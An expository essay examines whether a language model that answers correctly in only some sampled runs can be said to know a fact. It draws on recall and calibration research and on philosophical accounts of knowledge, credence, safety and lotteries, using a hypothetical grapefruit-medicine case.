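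Their test of knowledge is harder, since the model must pass all four questions without seeing the passage. If a model passes the first test on a fact but fails the second, they count the fact as stored but not recalled. They ran both tests on 13 models and graded more than four million answers. The table shows five of the models. Its last column covers facts that a model recalled only when it reasoned before answering.

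| Model | Facts encoded | Encoded but not recalled directly | Share of these recovered by reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98% | 26% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 34% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 36% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96% | 30% | 34% |
| Gemma3-27B | 76% | 40% | 21% |

Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5, both now superseded, had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts but failed to recall 26 to 34 percent directly. When a model of this class gives a wrong answer about something in Wikipedia, it is more likely to have failed to recall the fact than to have never stored it.

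Part of the gap comes from the scoring rules, because a model needs to pass only one of the two encoding tasks but all four of the knowledge questions. With eight samples each, a model with a true success rate of 60 percent on all six would pass the encoding test about 83 percent of the time and the knowledge test about 12 percent, despite being equally good at both. Calderon and colleagues chose this difference deliberately, reasoning that one success is enough to show storage, while knowledge should hold up when a question is reworded. When they raised the threshold from one half to 99 percent, the leading models still encoded nearly all the facts, which a model with a 60 percent rate throughout could not have done.

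Recall also failed more often for obscure facts and for questions that reversed the direction of the source text. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5 percent of the facts from the most visited pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least visited, but it directly recalled 85 percent of the stored facts from the most visited pages and only 63 percent of those from the least visited. GPT-5 recalled 83 percent of its stored facts when the question ran in the same direction as the source text and 74 percent when it was reversed. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the models, so the models could often recognise an answer that they failed to produce.

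### What reasoning recovers

If a wrong answer comes from poor recall, reasoning before answering should help. In models trained to reason, it recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that were encoded but not directly recalled, compared with at most 20 percent of the facts that had failed the encoding test.

Reasoning probably did not produce this result just by making the answers more varied. With more variety, a model that was wrong in all eight samples might give the right answer twice, but that would not count as knowledge under the more-than-half rule. Greater variety tends to even out the shares of the competing answers, just as raising the temperature to 2 moved a 40 percent rate to 45 percent but could never take it past 50.

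Calderon and colleagues therefore checked whether reasoning led models to get more questions right consistently, or only to get more right at least once. In nearly all the models trained to reason, it did both. The researchers prompted the Gemma3 models, which had no such training, to think step by step. Three of the four gave at least one correct answer to more questions but were consistently right on fewer, as would happen if their answers became more varied. A reasoning model might also work out the answer from other facts. The researchers think this less likely, because each question asks for a single fact that needs no chain of deductions, but they accept that the dependence on encoding does not rule it out.

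In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied how reasoning helps models recall facts. They used three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, so the stored facts were the same in both conditions. They drew up to 100 samples per question. With reasoning on, the models gave correct answers that did not appear in 100 samples with it off. In some cases, reasoning nearly doubled the share of questions with at least one correct answer.

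One experiment replaced the reasoning of Gemini-2.5-Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, this filler raised accuracy from 20.6 to 26.2 percent on one set of questions and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on another. The filler contains no information about the question, so the improvement must come from what the model already had. Very long filler lowered accuracy again.

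The content of the reasoning also matters. The model gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without reasoning, but got it right when it reasoned by listing the kings in order. The researchers then removed the statement that gave the answer away and supplied the remaining facts with the question. The model was right again, even with reasoning switched off. Recalling related facts seems to help the model recall the missing one.

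The same process can also lead a model to a wrong answer. On one question set, 41 percent of final answers were correct when every factual claim in the reasoning was true, and 26 percent when at least one was false. The gap is partly due to hard questions, which produce more errors in both the reasoning and the answer, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question. In the grapefruit case, a false statement early in the reasoning could lead a model that has stored the warning to answer with a confident "Yes".

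A reasoning model may not reason in the way that best helps it recall stored facts. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found that reasoning models do not recall facts as well as they can by default, and that further training improves their recall. The rate at which a model gives the correct answer with reasoning on may therefore understate what it has stored.

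### Slips and guesses

Educational testing has a standard way of describing the gap between knowing and answering. Designers of tutoring software use a method called Bayesian knowledge tracing, which goes back to Corbett and Anderson (1994), in *Knowledge tracing*. It treats a pupil as either knowing a skill or not knowing it. A pupil who knows it may still answer wrongly, which is a *slip*, and one who does not may answer correctly, which is a *guess*. If $s$ is the probability of a slip and $g$ the probability of a correct guess, then

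$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{known})(1-s) + \left(1-P(\text{known})\right)g$$

If the grapefruit model knows the fact, $P(\text{known})$ is 1, the second term disappears, and a rate of 60 percent means the model slips 40 percent of the time. If it does not know the fact, the first term disappears, and the same rate means 60 percent of its guesses are right. The formula fits both cases exactly. A rate of 95 percent likewise fits a known fact with 5 percent slips or an unknown one with 95 percent lucky guesses, though the second is hard to believe unless something such as a habit of advising caution pushes the model towards the right answer.

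An intermediate value of $P(\text{known})$ cannot explain a long-run rate of correct answers between $g$ and $1-s$. In a classroom, such a value represents the tutor's uncertainty about a pupil, or the share of pupils who have learned the skill. But on the storage view, a model with fixed parameters either has the fact in every run or lacks it in every run, so its long-run rate must be $1-s$ if it has the fact and $g$ if it doesn't.

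The verdict then depends on the values an expert assumes. *BEAGLE* (2026), a system for simulating learners, uses standard values of 0.05 for slips and 0.20 for guesses. With these, each correct answer multiplies the odds that the pupil knows the skill by 4.75 ($0.95/0.20$), and each wrong answer divides them by 16 ($0.80/0.05$). Tutoring software also allows for learning between questions, but a model learns nothing from runs in fresh conversations, so that adjustment isn't needed here.

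Suppose a model answers correctly 95 percent of the time if it knows a fact and 20 percent of the time if it is guessing. Starting from even odds, 63 correct answers in 100 would give a probability of about 1 percent that the model knows the fact, and 65 would give about 99 percent. Two more correct answers cannot make that much difference. The result swings so sharply because the calculation allows only those two rates, and a measured rate in the sixties fits neither. At 60 correct answers in 100, these rates make it almost certain that the model doesn't know the fact. An expert who assumed that a model is wrong 40 percent of the time when it knows the fact, and right 5 percent of the time when it guesses, would conclude from the same answers that the model almost certainly knew.

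Tutoring programs often let a pupil move on when the estimated probability that the pupil knows a skill reaches 0.95. This is different from requiring 95 percent of answers to be correct. *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models* (Meng, Zhang and Lin, 2026) explains that the threshold was developed for the probability of knowing, whereas newer neural systems estimate the probability that the next answer will be correct. With the standard values, a pupil exactly at the threshold would answer correctly about 91 percent of the time. A pupil starting from even odds of knowing the skill would cross the threshold after two correct answers in a row.

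Beck and Chang (2007), in *Identifiability*, showed that a record of answers may reveal little about what pupils know. They gave three sets of parameter values that predict identical performance, starting at about 53 percent correct. The share of pupils who knew the skill at the start was 56 percent under one set, 36 percent under another, and only 1 percent under the last. Doroudi and Brunskill (2017), in *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, replied that this was not a true identifiability problem, because enough data could separate the explanations. But their argument concerns pupils who learn as they practise. Running one question repeatedly on an unchanging model yields only a single rate of correct answers, which is not enough to determine whether the model knows the answer and sometimes slips or doesn't know it and sometimes guesses correctly.

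Researchers sometimes limit the slip and guess rates in advance. The course notes *KT Learning Lab 1* list several limits. One requires the two rates to add up to less than 1, which allows either explanation of the 60 percent rate. Another requires each to be below 0.5, which allows a 40 percent slip rate but excludes a 60 percent guess rate. The strictest keeps slips below 0.1 and guesses below 0.3, which excludes both explanations. These limits keep estimates about pupils sensible, but they are not evidence about a language model, and a limit of 0.3 on guesses makes little sense for a yes-or-no question. To choose between the explanations, an expert needs evidence such as a completion test or a comparison with and without reasoning.

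### Whether the classifier adds something of its own

A trained classifier might succeed because of what it learned in its own training rather than what the model knows. To guard against this, Gekhman and colleagues removed from the training set any question that appeared in the test set, and for marriages they made sure that no one asked about in one set was an answer in the other. A linear classifier also has little room to memorise facts, and this one did almost as well with half the training data.

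The classifier may have learned partly to favour clean, standard names because of how its training examples were chosen. Every correct example was the model's greedy answer and matched the dataset's wording exactly. The incorrect examples were sampled at a temperature of 2, so some may have been oddly worded. This preference would help the classifier in the 9 percent of questions where the true answer ranked first without being generated, because the researchers had added that answer in the dataset's own wording.

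This is unlikely to explain the whole result, since many wrong candidates, such as BMW, are clean names too. But it could explain some of it, and the classifier was only slightly ahead without the added answers. When it chose among answers that the models had generated themselves, it picked a correct one for 23.7 percent of questions, compared with 22.3 percent for choosing the answer with the highest generating probability and 21.2 percent for greedy decoding.

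Calderon and colleagues also write that the reliability of methods based on internal states "remains an open question". Neither their own evidence nor the evidence from switching reasoning on and off depends on a classifier. Even if the classifier results proved misleading, both would still support the general claim that models store facts they often fail to produce.

### From stored to known

Ranking an answer first also doesn't require believing it. A racegoer may think one horse has the best chance of winning, say one in three, without believing that it will win. In the Volvo example, the classifier gave "Volvo Buses" a score of 0.465, so it rated the answer slightly more likely to be wrong than right. Under the ranking definition, this still counts as perfect knowledge.

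A defender can reply that 0.465 is about seven times the score of the best wrong answer, and that Fierro and colleagues also define belief as high confidence compared with the alternatives. That is a fair reply for this example, but this view's definition requires no such margin. A correct answer that scored only slightly higher than each wrong answer would also meet it. The defender could add a minimum margin or a minimum score, but then the objection that thresholds are arbitrary would apply to this view too.

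An awkward objection to this view comes from researchers whose results support it. Calderon and colleagues state that reproducing a fact in its original context shows that it is encoded, "though it may not be known". They reserve "know" for facts that a model can recall across different questions. *Inside-Out*, by contrast, describes a model as perfectly knowing answers that it never produced in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman, Ben-David and Ofek co-wrote both papers, so the papers probably differ more in how they define knowledge than in how they explain the workings of models.

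Defenders of the storage view can accept the evidence and reject the stricter definition. A person who remembers a name after a minute's thought knew it before that minute began, and reasoning seems to do something similar for a model. This is a good argument that the model knew the fact in some sense. It gives much weaker support to the family's accusation that the model lied, which requires that the model believed its reply was false when it gave it. Someone who blurts out the wrong name while trying to recall the right one has not lied, and the company can make the same defense if the grapefruit warning was stored but not retrieved in that run. The storage view therefore helps the family show that the model knew about the warning but makes it harder to show that it lied.

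## The view that knowledge comes in degrees

On both the threshold view and the storage view, a model either knows the answer or doesn't. People who think that knowledge comes in degrees would say that if the grapefruit model answers correctly in 60 percent of runs, that figure is a complete answer to whether it knows. To them, asking whether the model "really" knew is like asking whether a forecaster who gave a 60 percent chance of rain really knew that it would rain.

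The view is attractive because it doesn't require a cutoff, such as 80 or 90 percent, for counting an answer as known. Experts who disagree about whether a model knows an answer can still agree on how often it gives that answer. But the view usually also treats this rate as a measure of something in the model, either a degree of knowledge or a *credence*, which is a degree of confidence in a proposition, from 0 to 1. Both readings face difficulties.

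### Training a model to predict its own rate

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic turned this idea into a training target in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They trained a model to estimate, before answering a question, the chance that it would answer correctly. They called this estimate P(IK), for "I know", although the target was the share of the model's answers, sampled at temperature 1, that were correct.

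They drew 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right and 10 were wrong, they put the question into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". An extra output added to the network then learned to give a probability $p$ for "I know". For this question its total penalty was

$$-20\ln p - 10\ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest when $p$ is two thirds. The network therefore never had to decide whether it knew an answer. For the grapefruit question, the target would be about 0.6.

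The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, accurately estimated its chance of answering new trivia questions correctly. When Kadavath and colleagues trained it only on trivia and tested it on arithmetic, code and story completion, it could still partly tell the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong, but its estimates were mostly too low. The estimates rose when the researchers supplied a relevant source text with the question, as expected if the estimates track what the model can answer.

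A footnote credits Owain Evans with an example of how such a rate can mislead. Suppose someone asks a model to name a composite number (a whole number that is the product of two smaller ones) between 1 and 100. There are 74 of them, so a model that picked numbers at random would be right about three times in four without knowing what "composite" means.

More recent work on honesty makes the same target a definition. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, define a model's ideal confidence on a question $q$ as its expected accuracy, which they estimate from $k$ sampled replies $r_1, \dots, r_k$:

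$$\text{Confidence}^*(q) = \text{Accuracy}(q) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb{1}[r_i \text{ is correct}]$$

They used 20 samples at temperature 1. By this definition, a model that is right in 60 percent of runs should report 60 percent confidence, not 90 or 30.

Ni and colleagues distinguish this ideal from the confidence a model already has, which they estimate by counting how many sampled replies agree with the greedy one. A model that wrongly says "Yes" under greedy decoding and in 95 of 100 samples has 95 percent agreement but an ideal confidence of only 5 percent. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, agreement on trivia questions was generally higher than accuracy but closely correlated with it.

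The researchers trained models to predict how often their own answers would agree, which requires no answer key, and then corrected the predictions using questions with known answers. With 1,000 such questions, the models performed about 98 percent as well as with more than 560,000. A model's agreement with itself seems to contain most of the information needed, and a fairly small answer key can correct the scale of the predictions.

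### What calibration shows

The usual test of such numbers is *calibration*. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a calibrated model is right on 70 percent of the questions it answers with 70 percent confidence.

Calibration is a property of a set of questions and gives little information about any one of them. Suppose a model is 60 percent confident in its preferred answer to each of 100 medical questions, and 60 of those answers are right. The model is perfectly calibrated on that set, but this doesn't show whether its answer to the grapefruit question is one of the 60 right answers or one of the 40 wrong ones.

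A forecaster can also be well calibrated with very little knowledge. One who gave the yearly average chance of rain every morning would be well calibrated, but the forecasts would be useless for deciding whether to take an umbrella. A high calibration score is therefore a reason to trust a model's probabilities, but it doesn't show that the model knows much.

### Inferring a credence from repeated answers

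Keeling and Street describe how researchers infer a model's credence from its repeated answers. If a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 trials, researchers infer that it is about 95 percent confident that he directed the film. If it names him in only 40, they infer a confidence of about 40 percent. By the same reasoning, the grapefruit model has a credence of 0.6 that the patient should avoid the juice.

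Keeling and Street argue that researchers generally mean such claims literally. The claims describe a state inside the model that helps explain its behavior, as a person's confidence helps explain what the person does. Keeling and Street consider it plausible but unproven that models have such states. A classifier trained on a network's hidden states can predict better than chance whether a statement is true. The network therefore holds information about truth, but the states that carry it need not be beliefs. A classifier could also succeed if the model had desires that happened to be stronger for true statements. Even a belief-like state might mark a statement as true or false without recording any degree of confidence.

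A more specific objection to equating a model's credence with its answer rate is that the rate depends on temperature. If a model has a credence, the network's parameters presumably fix it, whereas the user chooses the temperature. The grapefruit model's rate changes with the temperature, and the model can't have a different credence at every setting. Top-p sampling raises the same problem.

Keeling and Street suggest in reply that the temperature used in training, typically 1, is not arbitrary. At that setting, the probabilities are the network's own estimates of the next token, which training has repeatedly corrected against real text. The same reasoning favours setting top-p to 1, which excludes no tokens. They accept that these two settings deal with the distortion.

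Even then, the rate at which a model gives an answer may not reflect its confidence. Keeling and Street write that "we lack a positive rationale" for treating the distribution of answers as evidence of credence, though they leave open that someone may provide one. A loaded die that lands on six in 60 percent of throws has a stable rate, but nobody thinks the die is 60 percent confident of anything. A stable rate is therefore not enough to show that a model has a degree of confidence, and something else has to connect the two.

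They also raise a problem about token probabilities. A model may give "Yes" a probability of 70 percent and "probably" 12 percent, and there is no obvious way to combine the two into one credence. An expert counting replies would face the same difficulty if the grapefruit model answered "Probably not" in some runs.

### Why answer frequencies might match accuracy

Researchers at Apple have since supplied part of the missing rationale. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers to each question at temperature 1, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. (Semantic entropy, a related measure, uses all the groups.) The researchers ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

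Their explanation begins with the penalty that pretraining reduces. Suppose that, on a set of questions with two possible answers, a model puts 70 percent on its preferred answer but is right only 60 percent of the time. Its average penalty is

$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696$$

If the model lowered its confidence to 60 percent on those questions, the penalty would fall to about 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining is unlikely to leave such an easy improvement unmade, so a model's answer frequencies should come to match its accuracy even though nobody trained it to do that.

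A model writes one token at a time, so to make "No" less likely overall, it has to start adjusting at the first token. It can do this only if the network can already estimate, from the question alone, how likely it is to produce each answer. The researchers tested this on grade-school mathematics by training a small add-on to predict a model's spread of answers before the model wrote anything. Models whose add-ons predicted well also tended to be well calibrated.

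The theory therefore predicts that *base models*, which have had only pretraining, will be well calibrated when they answer without reasoning first. Nakkiran and colleagues found good calibration in nearly all the base models they tested this way, including very small ones.

This partly answers Keeling and Street. If something in the network registers how likely each answer is, varies with the question and shapes the reply, it plays much of the role of a credence, and a loaded die has nothing like it. But the theory requires only that the network can predict its own answers. A prediction that "No" will come out in 60 percent of runs is about words, and a further argument is needed to show that the network has 60 percent confidence about grapefruit.

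### Whether the reply survives later training

The reply about temperature 1 depends on pretraining, but companies usually train base models further before selling them as chatbots. This training is often reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded replies more likely.

This later training can change the probabilities a great deal. Kadavath and colleagues found that models they had trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless were badly calibrated at temperature 1. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three sets of questions. For a question with two one-token answers, that adjustment would lower a rate of 95 percent to about 76 percent, and a rate of 60 percent to about 54 percent.

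Nakkiran and colleagues found a similar effect in three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version trained on example replies were reasonably well calibrated, but a third version, which was also trained on preferences between replies, was markedly worse. Across their tests, models trained on preferences were typically overconfident.

Reasoning before answering also disturbs calibration, sometimes in the opposite direction. When base models reasoned through grade-school mathematics problems, their most common final answer was almost always right but often appeared in only a modest share of runs. A rate of 60 percent would understate how reliable that answer is. Models trained further were underconfident on the same problems and overconfident on harder ones, so an expert can't apply one standard correction.

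Temperature 1 still leaves the finished network's probabilities unaltered. But the argument for privileging it was that those probabilities were estimates that training had corrected against real text, and reinforcement learning moves them towards whatever earns reward, which may be a confident tone. A defender of temperature 1 could instead choose whichever temperature restores calibration, such as 2.5. But finding it requires an answer key, so the result would reflect the model's record on other questions more than a state that one can read directly from the network. Kadavath and colleagues also warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature can repair.

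Users can't set the temperature for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. If one of these models answers a question correctly in 95 percent of samples, that is good evidence of how often the service gives the right answer, but much weaker evidence that the model has a credence of 0.95.

### People who guess twice

People's answers also vary when a question is repeated. In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people eight questions about the world, such as what percentage of its airports are in the United States. They then asked each person, without warning, for a second, different guess at every answer, some immediately and others three weeks later.

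The average of a person's two guesses tended to be closer to the truth than either guess alone. A second guess made immediately gave about a tenth of the benefit of asking another person, and one made three weeks later gave about a third.

Averaging the two guesses helped because their errors were partly independent and so partly cancelled out. If the true figure is 30 percent and someone guesses 24 and then 38, the average is 31. Averaging should not have helped if the first guess had used everything the person knew and the second had only added noise. Vul and Pashler concluded that a guess is like a draw from a range of possibilities in the person's mind. The longer delay probably helped because people had forgotten their first answers. A model in a fresh conversation has likewise not seen its earlier answers.

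The experiment weakens one objection to the degree view, that a speaker whose answers vary can't have a settled level of confidence. But it tested numerical estimates of quantities that few people would claim to know. Hardly anyone gives their own address correctly only 60 percent of the time. In people, such variation seems to go with estimating more than with knowing, so the parallel supports treating a 60 percent rate as uncertainty but gives little support to calling it 60 percent knowledge.

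### Whether knowing a fact comes in degrees

Most philosophers accept that confidence comes in degrees but deny that knowledge does. *The pragmatic dimension of knowledge* (Dretske, 1981) is a standard source for this position. Dretske holds that knowing that something is so, unlike being wealthy, does not come in degrees. One person can know a city or a topic better than another, but if a pharmacist and a patient both know that a medicine reacts with grapefruit juice, neither knows it more than the other.

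Everyday language seems to support the view that knowledge does not come in degrees. McGinn points out in *Degrees of Knowledge* that English has many words for degrees of belief, such as "suspect" and "certain", but none for degrees of knowledge. Jason Stanley has made a related argument from grammar. People say "very tall" and "taller than", but they don't say that someone "very knows" that Lima is the capital of Peru.

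Stanley was arguing against *contextualism*, the view that the standard for "know" shifts with the situation, as a threshold set by purpose does. Jaster, in *Contextualism and Gradability*, replies that a word's threshold can move between situations even if, in each situation, the word applies either completely or not at all. Blome-Tillmann, in *Gradability and Knowledge*, also defends contextualism, but calls Stanley's arguments powerful and stops comparing "know" to words like "tall". So the grammar counts against degrees of knowledge without ruling out a movable threshold.

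Dutant (2007), in *The Limited Gradability of “knows”*, notes exceptions, such as saying that someone knows something "well" or "better than" someone else, but concludes that "know well" comes in degrees and "know" does not. Grammar is limited evidence in any case, since people do not usually call anyone "very dead" even though dying can be gradual.

Hetherington (2005), in *Knowing (How It Is) That P*, challenges the orthodox view directly. Its defenders say that once a true belief has enough justification to be knowledge, further justification improves the person's position but not the knowledge. Hetherington replies that this only describes what knowledge would be like if the orthodox view were true. His own argument is that knowing a fact always involves knowing, to some extent, *how it is* that the fact holds:

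$$K(p) \leftrightarrow \exists d\; K^{H}_{d}(p)$$

Hetherington holds that a person knows that $p$ exactly when the person knows, to some degree $d$, how it is that $p$. For example, a surgeon who knows how the tendons and veins in a hand are arranged knows more fully than other people do that she has two hands. Since $d$ can increase, he concludes that knowledge can too.

By this standard, a pharmacist who understands how the juice interferes with the medicine knows the warning better than a patient who has only read the leaflet. But the correct-answer rate doesn't measure this understanding, because a model could say "No" in every run and be unable to explain why. Hetherington also states that his degrees are not degrees of psychological commitment, and that even the lowest is enough for knowing outright. His scale therefore has no point between not knowing and knowing at which to place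 a model with a 60 percent rate.

Other arguments come closer to supporting the degree view. *Knowledge Comes in Degrees* (2024) starts from the traditional analysis of knowledge as justified true belief. It argues that because justification is a necessary part of knowledge and can be better or worse, knowledge can be better or worse too. Changsheng Lai, who also believes that knowledge comes in degrees, finds a gap in arguments of this kind. A student's marks come in degrees and determine whether the student passes, but passing does not come in degrees. In *Epistemic Gradualism's Argument from Components*, Lai proposes to close the gap by treating knowledge as a spectrum, with no sharp line between knowing and not knowing. An AI that gives an answer in 60 percent of samples could then fall somewhere in the middle.

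Hetherington's later book *How to Know* offers another way to support this view, by treating all knowledge as a kind of ability. Abilities come in degrees, and an AI's rate of correct answers looks very much like a measure of ability, as an archer's 60 percent hit rate would be. Pavese (2017), in *Know How and Gradability*, resists inferring degrees of knowledge from degrees of skill. She argues that when people speak of partly knowing how to do something, or of knowing how to do it better than someone else, the degrees are a fairly superficial feature of language.

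An expert can report that a model answers correctly in 60 percent of runs without settling whether knowledge comes in degrees, because the report is true or false either way. Saying "the model 60 percent knew" also assumes the disputed theory that knowledge comes in degrees, and the evidence about credence, which is incomplete, does little to support that theory.

### Low confidence and partial knowledge

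Saying that a model "partly knew" can also hide a difference that matters to the family. Two models might each answer the grapefruit question correctly in 60 percent of runs. When asked, one always answers that grapefruit juice can raise the level of some medicines in the blood, and is unsure only whether this medicine is one of them. The other lacks this information and leans towards "No" only because it tends to advise caution.

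Both have low confidence about this medicine, but only the first has partial knowledge, because it knows a general fact outright and lacks a particular one. The rate cannot distinguish between them, though a few more neutral questions could. The difference matters in practice because the general fact alone might have sent the patient to a pharmacist, so a model that knew it and said only "Yes" left out something useful.

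### What an honest speaker would say at 60 percent

Philosophers disagree about what entitles someone to state something without qualification. Vollet (2020), in *Certainty and Assertion*, lists knowledge, truth and belief among the candidates and argues for certainty. A speaker with a credence of 0.6 lacks certainty and, on most accounts, knowledge. By either standard, such a speaker should not give an unqualified "Yes" or "No". If the grapefruit model has that credence, all 100 of its unqualified replies overstate its confidence, including the 60 that are correct.

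The 40 wrong replies are worse in another way, because each asserts something the model would consider less likely than not. A person with a credence of 0.6 in "No" who had to answer in one word would say "No" every time, but a model that samples its answers says "Yes" in 40 runs out of 100, with no sign of doubt. Under the definition Ren and colleagues use, whether that is lying depends on whether a confidence of 0.6 in "No" counts as believing it, a question the degree view was supposed to make unnecessary.

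An honest reply at 60 percent would be something like "Probably not, but I'm far from sure, so ask a pharmacist first." The training methods of Kadavath and colleagues and of Ni and colleagues could help a model give such a reply, because they aim to give the question about the same estimate in every run. Keeling and Street note that sampling also affects the words a model uses to express its confidence. But if the grapefruit model had expressed the same doubt in nearly all its runs, the patient would very probably have received a warning even with one of the forty wrong answers.

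## Whether errors in other samples count against the answer in dispute

Suppose the grapefruit model gives the warning in 95 percent of runs, and the patient received a "Yes" from one of the other 5 percent. The family says the AI knew the juice was dangerous. They could mean that the model knows this in general, since it usually answers correctly. They could also mean that it knew in the run that produced the "Yes".

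The difference seldom matters for a pharmacist, because one who knows about grapefruit juice will normally remember it when a patient asks. A model has the same parameters in every run but can write different text each time, so it may have a fact available in general and not use it in a particular run. *Model-level knowledge* is what the model knows across runs, and *run-level knowledge* is what it knew in one run when it made the statement.

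If the accusation is about the model, all the samples bear on it directly, and the errors count against knowledge. If it is about a single run, other samples matter only as evidence of what happened in that run. Judging each run separately can also give a yes or a no where the rate across samples gives neither. For example, a reasoning model that recalls the warning in only 60 of 100 runs would know in those runs and not in the others.

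The model-level reading has a strange result if 95 percent is enough for knowledge. If 10,000 patients asked the question, the model would contradict what it knows in about 500 replies without any reason to mislead the patients, and few people would call all of those replies lies.

### Whether the answer could easily have been wrong

Bertrand Russell imagined someone who looks at a clock at noon and sees that it reads noon, without realising that it stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The person's belief is true and they have a good reason for it, but most philosophers deny that it is knowledge, because the person was right by luck. If they had looked a few minutes earlier, they would have formed a false belief. The *safety condition*, whose best-known defenders are Timothy Williamson, Duncan Pritchard and Ernest Sosa, excludes such luck. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's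 *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, the condition is that a person knows something only if they could not easily have believed it falsely.

The three philosophers tolerate different amounts of error. For Williamson, someone who knows "could not easily have been wrong in a similar case", and a single false belief in any close case rules out knowledge. Sosa's original version is just as strict. Pritchard requires the belief to be true in all the very close cases in which the person forms it in the same way, but in only most of the less close ones. In 2005 he required truth in "nearly all, if not all" nearby cases, a wording quoted in *Knowledge Under Threat* (2012).

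Other samples look like very close cases, because the model, the question and the parameters are the same and only the random draws differ. Zhao (2020), in *How to Play the Lottery Safely?*, quotes Pritchard as treating a lottery win as very close to a loss, because only a few balls would have to fall differently. A different draw of tokens is an equally small change. By Pritchard's standard and Williamson's, then, a model that errs in 5 percent of runs doesn't know about grapefruit juice even when it gets the answer right. A weaker version of safety, which Sosa later preferred, requires truth only in most close cases. A model that is right in 95 percent of runs passes that test, but so does one that is right in 60 percent, so the test is a poor guide to the cases in dispute.

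The wrong samples count against the answer only if safety also covers beliefs in other propositions. The medicine reacts with the juice in every run, so the belief that it does is true whenever the model has it. A "Yes" sample expresses a different proposition, so it would never count as an error under a rule that only prohibits believing the original proposition falsely. Pritchard meets the same difficulty with mathematical truths, which could not have been false. He solves it by also requiring that the same method would not easily have led to a false belief in something else.

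Whether errors in other samples count also depends on what the method was. If it was "asking this model", all the samples count. If it was "answering after recalling the warning", only the runs that recalled the warning count, and nearly all of those may be correct. Williamson accepts that there is no neutral way to decide. In his view, whether a case is similar enough depends partly on whether we would already say that the person knows. An expert therefore can't settle the matter by comparing a list of samples with Williamson's definition.

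Even so, the safety literature helps decide which samples to count as errors. Someone who sees a car coming knows that it is coming, even if they could easily have been looking at a squirrel in a tree instead. Failing to form a belief in a close case does not count against knowledge the way forming a false one does. So a run in which the model says only "Ask a pharmacist" should not count as an error. A model that gives 60 warnings and 40 refusals has a much better claim to knowledge than one that gives 60 warnings and 40 assurances that the juice is fine, though both answer correctly 60 percent of the time.

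### Why a high probability may not be enough

Henry Kyburg introduced the lottery in 1961 as a puzzle about which claims it is rational to accept. In *Knowledge and Lotteries* (2004), John Hawthorne asks what a ticket holder can know. Hill and Schechter, in *Hawthorne's Lottery Puzzle and the Nature of Belief*, describe a fair lottery with ten million tickets, where each ticket has a 99.99999 percent chance of losing. Yet Hawthorne points out that, before the draw, people are reluctant to say they know a ticket will lose. If they are right, no probability short of certainty is enough by itself for knowledge, and raising the threshold from 95 percent to 99.9 percent would not help.

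The intuition is widespread but not universal. Hill and Schechter admit they are tempted to say one can know the ticket will lose, and Sosa holds that the ticket holder does know.

Zhao compares the ticket holder with someone who reads in a reliable newspaper that their ticket has lost. Most people would say the reader knows this, even if misprints are more common than winning tickets. They would also say a woman who drops a rubbish bag down a chute knows it will reach the basement, though a bag very occasionally snags. Pritchard explains this by saying that a win is a closer possibility than a snag. Zhao replies with a lottery in which ball 13 secretly swells after the tickets go on sale and no longer fits through the machine. A win is now a remote possibility for anyone who chose 13, but it would be odd if those players suddenly knew they would lose while the other players still did not.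 Zhao proposes an additional condition about the person's awareness of nearby ways of being wrong.

For a language model, the source of the answer seems to matter most. A model that gives the warning because it learned from texts about this medicine is more like the newspaper reader, whose source is good though imperfect. If a model says "No" only because most questions of this form have that answer, it is more like the ticket holder, who has only the odds to go on, even if the model is right 95 percent of the time.

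An expert who has measured the rate, and knows only that the model is right in 95 percent of runs, can be confident that a randomly chosen reply is correct. But this confidence also resembles a ticket holder's confidence that the ticket will lose. The lottery problem is therefore a better objection to inferring knowledge from the rate alone than to saying that a model with a 95 percent rate knows the answer.

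### People who know and still get it wrong

A strict safety condition is also hard to reconcile with ordinary memory. A man who calls his daughter by her sister's name one time in twenty still knows his daughter's name. According to a review of *Knowledge and Lotteries* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Hawthorne thinks a solution to the lottery puzzle should ideally leave very many everyday claims to knowledge true. If an occasional slip destroyed knowledge, many of those claims would be false.

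Colin Radford argued in 1966 that a person can know something without believing it. Ambardekar retells his example in *Why Knowledge Might Not Entail Belief*. Jean, a French Canadian, sincerely insists that he knows no English history. A friend quizzes him, and Jean answers hesitantly, fairly sure he is wrong. He gets five of the ten questions right, including the year of Queen Elizabeth's death, 1603, and then supposes he picked it up "on a Shakespeare course or somewhere". Radford concluded that Jean had known the date all along.

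Getting half the answers right is impressive when the questions are this hard to guess. But Jean answered ten different questions once each, so the example doesn't show how consistently he would have said 1603 if asked for the date ten times.

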